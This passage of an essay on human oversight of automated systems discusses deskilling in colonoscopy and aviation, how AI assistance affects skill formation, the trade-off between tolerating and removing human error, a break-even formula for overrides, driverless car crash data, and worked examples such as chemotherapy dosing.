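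Much of the fall also came from a few people. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, and the men's smaller drop could easily be chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

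Even if the software caused the whole decline, three months seems a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and it might wear off quickly.

A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with that. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

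| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so their loss, if any, was probably smaller than the Polish one. But they had no AI at all in the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI while it was on, so they may never have relied on it.

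The two studies also measured different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy barely changed, so the missing adenomas were probably less advanced. If many of those were under 5 millimetres, the Norwegian count would not have shown a similar loss.

Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over the three years after AI arrived. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

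Losses may be clearer after longer use. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### What pilots keep

Some job skills fade much more slowly than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They switched off different parts of the automation and graded how well the pilots flew.

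The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. With the autopilot off, and without the display that tells them how to move the controls, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses during arrival. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. All 16 had trained in this, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to work the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Casner said in Inside Science that a pilot has to build a mental picture, "rely on it, and update it." Seven pilots misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one made no navigational errors.

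The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots. When the altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 said something was wrong. But only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A pilot can evidently notice a fault and still not deal with it in time.

About every two minutes during the simulated flights, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigational errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their reasoning skills if they follow the flight while the computer navigates, and lose them if they think about other things in the free time. The study had 16 pilots and no test from before they used automation, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, practitioners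 who stay on the job keep their judgement only by continuing to think through the work that the machine now does.

### People who start with the machine

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI assistance affects people who have not yet learned the work. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks using Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

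The AI group scored 50% on average, and the group without AI scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill that reviewers of AI-written code need most. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The engineers without AI made more mistakes during the task, and the researchers think that fixing those mistakes taught them to debug.

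Anthropic, where the study took place, breaks down the AI group's results by how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
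| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Engineers who asked the assistant only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI, while those who had it fix their errors learned least and took longest. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came right after the tasks, so the study can't show whether the gap would last.

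Newcomers can also lose their chance to practise when a machine makes no decisions at all. In 2019 Matt Beane published a study of surgical trainees at US teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so trainees learn by doing more and more of the operation. With a surgical robot, the surgeon can control the instruments alone from a console, and trainees did much less of the operation. Only a minority became competent. These trainees specialised early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed away from the operating room, and operated near the limits of their ability with little supervision. Beane called this "shadow learning". It was a worrying way to train surgeons because patients bore some of the risk.

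An AI that points things out to trainees may build their skill instead. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of colonoscopy quality than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. But a box around a polyp could plausibly teach a trainee what to look for, whereas an assistant that writes a whole program gives the user little reason to learn how the program works.

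Employers may not notice whether programmers use AI alongside practice or in place of it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) argues that both groups can produce the same work with AI. He followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and linked them to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. His findings suggest that qualifying for these contests favours people who use AI alongside practice.

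### Losing the feel for normal work

There is less direct evidence on whether people lose their feel for what is normal. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor who goes straight to the marked spots would spend less time looking at healthy tissue, and so might become worse at noticing when unmarked tissue looks odd.

The problem could be worse for reviewers who see only what a machine has flagged. In the earlier example of AI agents' commands, the classifier flagged about 49, and nearly one in five of those was dangerous. A programmer who saw only flagged commands for a year would have a distorted sense of what an ordinary command looks like. She could still recognise one that deletes a database, but a milder fault might seem routine by comparison. Adding 49 random commands to her queue would give her ordinary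 ones to compare against, but it would double her reading.

### Skills that checking needs

Not every lost skill matters. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can handle many of those complications with the newer methods.

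AI may make some diagnostic skills unnecessary in the same way. According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. If that gap holds in ordinary practice, patients gain little from a doctor who can attempt a diagnosis alone but usually gets it wrong.

Chehade's example is about taking over the work, though, while checking it requires the ability to recognise a problem. His younger colleagues lost a fallback they no longer needed, but they could still see that a patient was bleeding. Someone checking an AI's diagnosis has to recognise when it doesn't fit the patient. A programmer can probably forget the exact wording of commands, but still needs to work out why a program fails. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what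 AI had made possible. Thirty-seven percent described work that had previously been beyond their reach, and they are likely to be worst at checking that work.

People often learn to judge work by doing it, so it is hard to keep the skills needed for checking while dropping the rest. If Shen and Tamkin are right about why their unaided engineers did better, those engineers learned to find faults by making some. Programmers whose employer requires them only to read code might therefore never learn to read it well.

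Doctors may keep some responsibilities even when the machine has better judgement. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman in the Annals of Internal Medicine. They hold that doctors must weigh each patient's circumstances, accept risk and answer for the outcome, however accurate AI becomes. But a doctor who answers for a diagnosis she can't assess is close to being what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

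### Leaving the check to another program

A second program could do the checking instead. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than the human testers did, so people are not always the better checkers. However, two programs may miss the same errors.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. A skilled person catches 60% of the errors, and a person whose skill has faded catches 30%. A second program catches 80% if its mistakes are unrelated to the first program's. In a second case, half the errors are of a kind neither program can detect, and the second program catches 80% of the rest. The table assumes that the people's mistakes are unrelated to the programs'.

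| Checker | Errors missed if the programs' mistakes are unrelated | Errors missed if they share a blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled person | 20 | 20 |
| Person with faded skill | 35 | 35 |
| Second program | 10 | 30 |
| Second program and skilled person | 4 | 12 |
| Second program and person with faded skill | 7 | 21 |

The second program prevents more errors than the skilled person if the two programs' mistakes are unrelated, but fewer if they share a blind spot. When a person works with the second program, a skilled person prevents only three more errors than a deskilled one in the first case, but nine more in the second.

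The last two rows may overrate people. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reports on a JAMA Internal Medicine paper arguing that clinicians' reasoning errors and chatbots' errors add to each other rather than cancel out. A person who learned the work from the first program might also share its blind spot.

To find out which column applies, an organisation needs a way to recognise errors that both programs missed. Sometimes events reveal them, as when a patient returns with a cancer that nobody saw. Otherwise someone has to examine a sample, which takes the skill the organisation was hoping to do without. A few people with that skill might be enough to test the programs, even if there were far too few to check every output.

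### Keeping the skill alive

Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The problem is old. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, points out that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real.

Periodically handing tasks back to people can sharpen their attention, but it may not be enough to maintain their skills. The Polish centres were already doing something like this, since doctors still did 47% of colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If the study did detect deskilling, then working without AI almost half the time did not prevent it.

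Manual practice can also harm patients. Suppose a doctor does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and AI raises her detection rate by 8 percentage points. If she does 100 without it to stay in practice, about eight patients go home with adenomas that she would have found with AI. Suppose this practice keeps her unaided detection rate from falling by 6 points, and the AI breaks down during 20 of the other 900 colonoscopies. The practice then helps about one patient during breakdowns, which isn't enough to justify it. To make up the difference, it would also have to raise her detection rate on the 880 AI-assisted colonoscopies by about 0.8 percentage points. Such a small gain is plausible, but neither colonoscopy study measured it. If AI doesn't improve detection for experienced doctors, as in Norway, their patients lose nothing when they practice without it.

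Rotation gives the manual work to one person at a time. If ten doctors each worked without AI for one month in ten, they would do as much work without it as if each did a tenth of their work that way every month, but each would wait nine months between turns. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which pilots' reasoning skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying, while their hand skills held up well. If colonoscopy is similar, shorter and more frequent turns would be better.

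Practising on simulators avoids harm to patients, though it still takes up staff time. Casner and colleagues think simulators can help maintain reasoning skills. But the pilots who said their airlines had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better than other pilots when the instruments failed. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures, which may not prepare pilots for others.

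For newcomers, the simplest remedy is to teach the work before providing the AI. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025) reports that some medical schools have considered banning AI for students' first years. The pilots offer some support for this, since they learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, and they kept that skill. How much output is lost depends on the task. AI saved Shen and Tamkin's engineers only about two minutes, but Anthropic estimates that it cuts the time for some familiar tasks by 80%, so a trainee who did those by hand would take five times as long.

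According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the American College of Physicians treats deskilling as an ethical risk that physicians are responsible for, as well as a problem for health systems. But individual physicians often can't arrange to practice without AI. In Poland, for example, the equipment switched the AI on and off automatically.

Employers would also need to know whether a remedy was working. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that it is much easier to tell from existing records how people use the skills they have than whether they are gaining new ones. The Polish researchers could measure unaided detection only because the software was off on some days. A hospital that used the software every day could not measure unaided detection unless the software failed.

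## Whether to tolerate human error or remove it

Keeping people skilled enough to check a machine takes staff time and sometimes harms patients, so an employer may reasonably ask whether to keep them at all. Because Adam Hart was free to refuse to give the fluids, he could also have withheld them from a patient who needed them. An organisation can accept such mistakes in order to have someone who can correct the machine (error tolerance), or it can try to prevent them with rules, barriers or full automation (error reduction).

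### When a person adds value

As before, p is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong and d is the overseer's detection rate. Her false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that she replaces with wrong ones. Out of N outputs, she fixes N × p × d and spoils N × (1 − p) × f. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, she does more good than harm only when

p × d > (1 − p) × f

The table shows 10,000 outputs from the hospital's system, checked by a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors and overrides 0.5% of the correct outputs.

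| Share of outputs that are wrong | Fixed | Spoiled | Net result | She breaks even if a missed error is this many times as bad as a false override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 60 | 49.5 | 10.5 fewer errors | 0.8 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 49.75 | 19.75 more errors | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 49.95 | 43.95 more errors | 8.3 |

This reviewer stops being useful once the machine's error rate falls below about 0.83%. One false override in 200 is a good record, and the judges who overrode risk scores seem to have done far worse. Yet if the machine's error rate were 0.5%, she would have to reduce her false overrides to about one in 330 just to break even.

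The two mistakes rarely cost the same. If a missed error costs M and a false override costs V, the condition becomes

p × d × M > (1 − p) × f × V

The last column of the table gives the ratio of M to V at which her review does as much good as harm. At an error rate of 0.5%, it does more good than harm if missing an error is more than 1.7 times as bad as spoiling a correct output. If her attention has faded and she corrects only 15% of the errors, the ratio rises to 6.6.

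Employers can also restrict overrides without banning them. Suppose the hospital lets the reviewer override the improved system only if a colleague agrees, and the colleague blocks 80% of her bad overrides but also a third of her good ones. She then fixes 20 errors and spoils about 10 correct outputs, so she again does more good than harm. If the colleague had blocked the same proportion of good and bad overrides, she would have done less harm than before, but still more harm than good. A restriction that discourages overrides in general, such as the threat of discipline that Melissa Beebe described, is likely to have that same effect.

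### The case for tolerance

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run industrial plants, thought it was a mistake to treat errors as a separate kind of behaviour. *The role of error in organizing behaviour* (Rasmussen, 2003; first published in 1990) argues that researchers should instead study how people control their behaviour in complex environments. People adapt to their work by trying things, and they find the limits of what is safe partly by crossing them. A typist who never hit a wrong key would not know how fast she could type. If errors come from the same process as learning, a designer can't remove errors without also removing learning, but can make errors visible and reversible, so that people notice when they have crossed a limit and can get back.

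Gilbert, Amalberti and colleagues (2007), in *Errors and Failures*, reached a similar view after a series of French research seminars. They describe operators who regularly make errors and then fix, accept or ignore them. These operators focus on managing the risk of losing control of the situation. In this account, safety comes mainly from people's capacity to make up for errors and failures, and much less from following rules. They compare safety to immunity, which develops only through exposure to threats.

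They also claim, more boldly, that disasters often happen when an organisation concentrates too hard on eliminating errors, or when automation hides the cycle in which people err, notice and recover, but they give no count of such disasters. They admit that their ideas are immature and still need testing, especially for whole organisations, because the best evidence comes from individual operators and small teams. They add that their approach would demand constant attention from everyone involved, which is a serious drawback because people are bad at sustaining attention.

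René Amalberti, one of the group, had argued in 2001 that as a transport system approaches one disaster per 10 million events, the usual methods of suppressing errors and breakdowns may stop helping or even do harm. Rules accumulate, people get less practice at recovering from trouble, and accidents become too rare to learn much from.

Norway's railways allow a rough check of this argument. *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) estimated the risk of a fatal train accident in 2011 at 3.7 per billion train-kilometres. That is about one fatal accident per 5 million trips of 50 kilometres, which is close to Amalberti's level. The risk of most kinds of accident had been falling by 3% to 5% a year since 1962, with no clear sign of levelling off.

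However, a floor would be hard to detect with so few accidents. Elvik and Voll's model predicts one fatal train accident about every six years. At that rate, there is an 18% chance of ten years without a fatal accident. If a new safety measure halved the rate, the chance would be 43%. A railway manager could therefore introduce a useless rule, see no fatal accidents for ten years and wrongly conclude that the rule had worked.

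The Norwegian drivers adapted to their safety equipment, as Amalberti's argument would suggest. Trains passed a stop signal close to 700 times a year, often because the signal was faulty or changed too late. Automatic brakes and other barriers backed up the signals, and none of these events had led to a collision since 2000. One driver admitted, "you use ATC [automatic train control] now and then for automatic stopping". Collisions became rarer even though this reliance looks like complacency. It may do little damage as long as the brakes work.

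Gilbert and colleagues wanted evidence that minor errors and serious accidents don't rise and fall together. Elvik and Voll report that staff on Norway's main lines recorded 2,722 incidents in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011, with no matching rise in accidents. That could mean that small errors are harmless if people deal with them, or that staff had become more willing to report incidents.

### How often people recover

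If safety depends on making up for errors, it matters how many errors people notice. In 1984 the psychologist David Woods analysed 99 simulated emergencies with 23 crews from nuclear power plants. The crews caught about half of their errors in carrying out a plan, such as operating the wrong control. They caught none of their misdiagnoses, which were discovered only when someone from outside stepped in with a fresh view. A crew that has misread the situation will see each correct step in the wrong plan as a success. Even experienced crews like these missed their misdiagnoses, which limits what tolerating error can achieve.

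People also need time to catch an error before it does harm. David Bates and colleagues reported in 1995 that staff at two Boston hospitals had intercepted 48% of the errors made when a doctor ordered a drug, but none of those made when a nurse gave it. Several people handle an order before the drug reaches the patient, whereas an injection goes straight into the patient.

The best-known evidence of people making up for machine malfunctions comes from airline crews. A working group of US regulators and industry experts reported in 2013, based on cockpit observations, that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA combined this figure with an estimate of how many accidents involve human error, and calculated that pilots handle about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident to which human error contributes.

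Many malfunctions are minor and the aircraft would have landed safely anyway, so pilots prevent fewer than 157,000 accidents for each one they help to cause. But crews still prevent more accidents than they contribute to if more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have ended in an accident without them. That seems very likely in today's aircraft, which engineers designed to be flown by a crew. We can infer less from the ratio about aircraft designed to fly without one.

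### The case for reduction

Amalberti also co-wrote one of the clearest arguments for restricting people, *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005). The paper compared accident rates across industries and examined what the safest ones had given up. Nuclear power and civil aviation, with fewer than one disaster per million exposures, had limited their workers' discretion and autonomy. At the other extreme, experts who push their own limits without restraint face risks of around one in 100. Lack of skill hardly explains the danger, since climbers who have reached more than three of the Himalayan peaks above 8,000 metres have a risk of death above one in 30.

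Their most telling comparison is between surgeons and anaesthetists, who work in the same operating room. Patients often choose their surgeon by name but accept whichever anaesthetist is on duty, much as airline passengers accept any pilot. Anaesthetists have standardised their work so thoroughly that one can replace another. The risk of a fatal error is near one in 10,000 for surgery and near one in a million for anaesthesia. But standardisation can't explain the whole hundredfold gap, because the anaesthesia figure covers only fairly healthy patients, and cutting someone open is dangerous however well surgeons standardise it.

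Amalberti's two arguments are compatible because they concern different stages. Restrictions can reduce an industry's disaster rate from one in 1,000 events to one in a million, but may stop working after that. Most automated systems that people review are far from the later stage. If 0.5% of the hospital system's outputs are wrong, and only one wrong output in 1,000 leads to a disaster, the disaster rate is still 50 times the level at which Amalberti expected trouble.

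Amalberti and colleagues add that standardisation needs stable conditions, which emergency surgery and intensive care often lack. Restrictions that reduce one risk can also increase another. Stricter rules on who may give blood cut the transmission of HIV and hepatitis tenfold, but they also reduced the number of donors, so there may be no blood for a patient in traumatic shock.

### Barriers and who designs them

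Engineers prefer barriers that work whether or not anyone is paying attention. An interlock, for example, can stop a machine from restarting until the maintenance crew has finished. Prescribing software can be a similar barrier against medication errors. At a Boston hospital, Bates and colleagues found that serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55% after doctors began ordering drugs by computer. Preventable injuries from drugs fell by only 17%, which could have been due to chance.

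A barrier that nobody can pass also stops people who have good reason to pass it. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a nearly absolute block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, a combination that can cause bleeding. Clinicians who met the block gave up the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% under the usual procedure. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

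Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *Safety III* (2020) that engineers keep operators in a system because operators can vary what they do, and would automate the job if strict compliance were enough. She thinks that people who present the handling of human error as a choice between trusting workers and constraining them have misunderstood engineering. She is criticizing Erik Hollnagel, who contrasts an older approach he calls Safety-I, in which people are mainly a hazard, with Safety-II, which studies how their adjustments make things go right. Leveson calls Safety-I a straw man that she has not encountered in 40 years of work.

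Leveson does not accept that constraints are therefore bad. Few people would want to remove the check that catches a prescription for a lethal dose, and such a check can simply prompt the doctor to confirm the order. Cockpit doors lock to keep attackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a lock to keep his captain out and flew the airliner into a mountain. Leveson would still keep the lock, because she considers such cases much less likely than an attack.

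In her view, people can rescue a system only if its designers have given them timely information about what has gone wrong and controls that let them act. Autopilots have compensated for a failing engine until they no longer could, leaving the pilots too little time to diagnose the problem, a danger Bainbridge had described in 1983. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus had touched down, but its computers registered it as still in the air and blocked the pilots from using reverse thrust. Beebe faced the same kind of obstacle.

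Leveson is persuasive about what oversight requires. She is less persuasive when she says that Safety-II is likely to lead to unnecessary accidents, because she doesn't compare the records of organisations that use it with those of organisations that don't. She is also promoting an approach of her own. Safety-I may exist outside engineering. Gilbert and colleagues found a similar set of beliefs among the authorities that regulate dangerous activities, and Leveson concedes that Hollnagel's description might fit workplace safety, where auditors check whether staff follow procedures.

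### Taking the driver out

Driverless taxis are the most thorough example of error reduction, because nobody sits at the wheel to correct the machine's driving or make it worse. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, gives results from outside the company in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

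| Source and period | Miles without a human driver | Kind of crash | Compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Any that a person would normally report to police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |

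The main difficulty is that companies must report minor crashes that human drivers leave unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, the full version of the IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash and kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, where human drivers would have had about 200. Waymo instead raised its estimate of the human injury rate to account for crashes that nobody reports, and adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drive.

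The two methods agree closely on injuries, but neither is independent of Waymo, since both use mileage that the company publishes voluntarily and crash reports that it files. The results also vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had few miles of data. Waymo has not yet driven far enough to compare death rates reliably. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

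These figures compare the machine with ordinary drivers, some of them drunk or half asleep, so they don't show whether it would be safer with an attentive supervisor. Another 25 of Waymo's reportable crashes happened while a person was supervising, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for these because Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless trips.

A supervisor adds value only if she prevents more harm than she causes. Waymo's cars are in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever is at fault. Suppose she could prevent half of them, which is generous because other drivers cause many. She would then have to cause fewer than one injury crash in every 3 million miles by taking over when she shouldn't. Human drivers on these streets are in one about every 265,000 miles.

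Some failures still need a person to handle them. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. A human driver who had felt the impact would probably have stopped and looked. The crash helped to end Cruise's driverless programme. A system with a low crash rate can still have a few failures that almost any person would have avoided, and the public may judge it by those.

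### People and AI together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested more generally whether people and AI do better together than apart. Their 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

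The results behind this average depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone, which matters for oversight. Where people were better, the combination beat both, outperforming the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. The condition for added value predicts this pattern. A person who is right more often than the machine probably also has a better idea of when to overrule it. When the machine is better, she has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. The losses came in tasks where people chose between options, as reviewers do. The combinations did significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as a piece of writing.

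Most of these experiments gave the person and the AI the same information and asked for one answer, so they left out the main advantage of an embedded practitioner. Such a study would not have included anything like Hart's catheter. The experiments also seldom divided the work so that each side did the part it was better at.

A newer trial from Sweden did change how radiologists and AI divided the work. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with the help of AI. The AI sent the riskiest scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. In a 2026 follow-up, cancers that appeared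 between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

The trial had no group in which the AI read the scans alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's performance. But it does show that a person and an AI together can do better than two people when the AI determines where the second person should look. This is closer to having a classifier pass doubtful commands to a programmer than to asking a radiologist to approve every answer the AI gives.

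### What the choice depends on

How much freedom to give the overseer depends largely on whether people can undo a mistake, how soon it shows, whether the person's failures are independent of the machine's, and who bears the loss.

| Task | Can people undo a mistake? | When does it show? | Are the person's failures independent? | Who loses most? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agent edits a separate copy of a program | Yes, within minutes | At once if a test fails, perhaps never if the defect is silent | Partly, if she doesn't rely on the agent's own tests | The programmer, until others use the program |
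| Nurse responds to a sepsis alert | Sometimes | Within hours | Yes, if she examines the patient | The patient |
| Driver supervises a self-driving car | No | Within seconds | Mostly, if she is watching | People in and around the car |
| Software sets a chemotherapy dose | No | After days or weeks | Only if somebody checks the source data afresh | The patient |

Noticing an error early helps only if there is time to act on it. An automated car's mistakes show almost at once, but the person supervising it may have only a second or two to respond. The car therefore works best with either a person who is actively driving or, if the machine is good enough, no driver at all.

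The programmer is in a much easier position. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes to her separate copy and 0.5% are wrong. As before, she corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly undoes 0.5% of the good changes. If a missed error costs her 60 minutes later on and a false override costs 5 minutes, because she can restore the agent's version, then checking saves

30 × 60 − 49.75 × 5 = about 1,550 minutes

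She therefore does more good than harm, even though she makes more mistakes than she fixes. She should be free to override anything she likes. But 1,550 minutes spread over 10,000 changes is only about nine seconds each, so reading every change would not be worth her time. When mistakes are easy to undo, there is less need to require permission for overrides and less need to review changes. Automatic tests and an occasional careful look would suit her better than an approval prompt for each change.

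This holds only while the changes stay in her copy. If a missed error wastes a total of 20 hours of users' time once the program is public, it is worth spending up to about three and a half minutes checking each change. It is therefore sensible to put a barrier just before release, or before any command that deletes live data. She also needs enough practice to recognise bad changes, or the share she catches will gradually fall below 60%.

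The chemotherapy dose needs a different arrangement. In 1994 a doctor at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston took the total dose for a four-day course to be the daily dose. Betsy Lehman, a health columnist at the Boston Globe, received four times the intended amount of a toxic drug and died. The nurses and pharmacists who let the order through were all taking part in the work. A check of the records uncovered the overdose about ten weeks later.

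Suppose software now sets the doses and gets 10 in 10,000 wrong. A pharmacist recognises six of these but also doubts about 50 correct ones. If she could change doses on her own authority, she would correct six and make 50 wrong. If she can only stop a dose and ask about it, her mistaken doubts lead to 50 phone calls instead. At half an hour each, the calls take 25 hours, or about four hours for every wrong dose she stops, which is worthwhile if even one of the six would have killed somebody.

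So the pharmacist should be free to stop any dose but not to change one on their own. This works because a short delay rarely harms a patient waiting for chemotherapy. It would not work for Hart's patient, whose blood pressure was dangerously low, because doing nothing was also a risk and somebody had to choose a treatment.

A maximum dose set in the software would catch the largest errors without relying on anyone's attention. Lehman was in a research trial in which even the correct dose was very high, so the limit would have to fit the treatment. Some patients will still need an exception, which a second doctor could approve after calculating the dose from scratch, so as not to be influenced by the number on the screen. The patient's weight also needs a fresh check. If the software and the pharmacist both take a wrong weight from the chart, the pharmacist will almost never catch the error,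 however careful she is. Having a nurse weigh the patient again would help more than adding a third signature.

The hospital pays for the 25 hours of phone calls, while the patient bears most of the harm from an overdose. A manager who looked only at the pharmacy's budget would see 50 needless calls and six useful ones, and might tell the pharmacist to ask less often. The hospital would then be like the checker who lost only 10 of the 200 minutes wasted by each missed error. For a task like this, a regulator or the hospital's board has good reason to set the amount of checking in advance.
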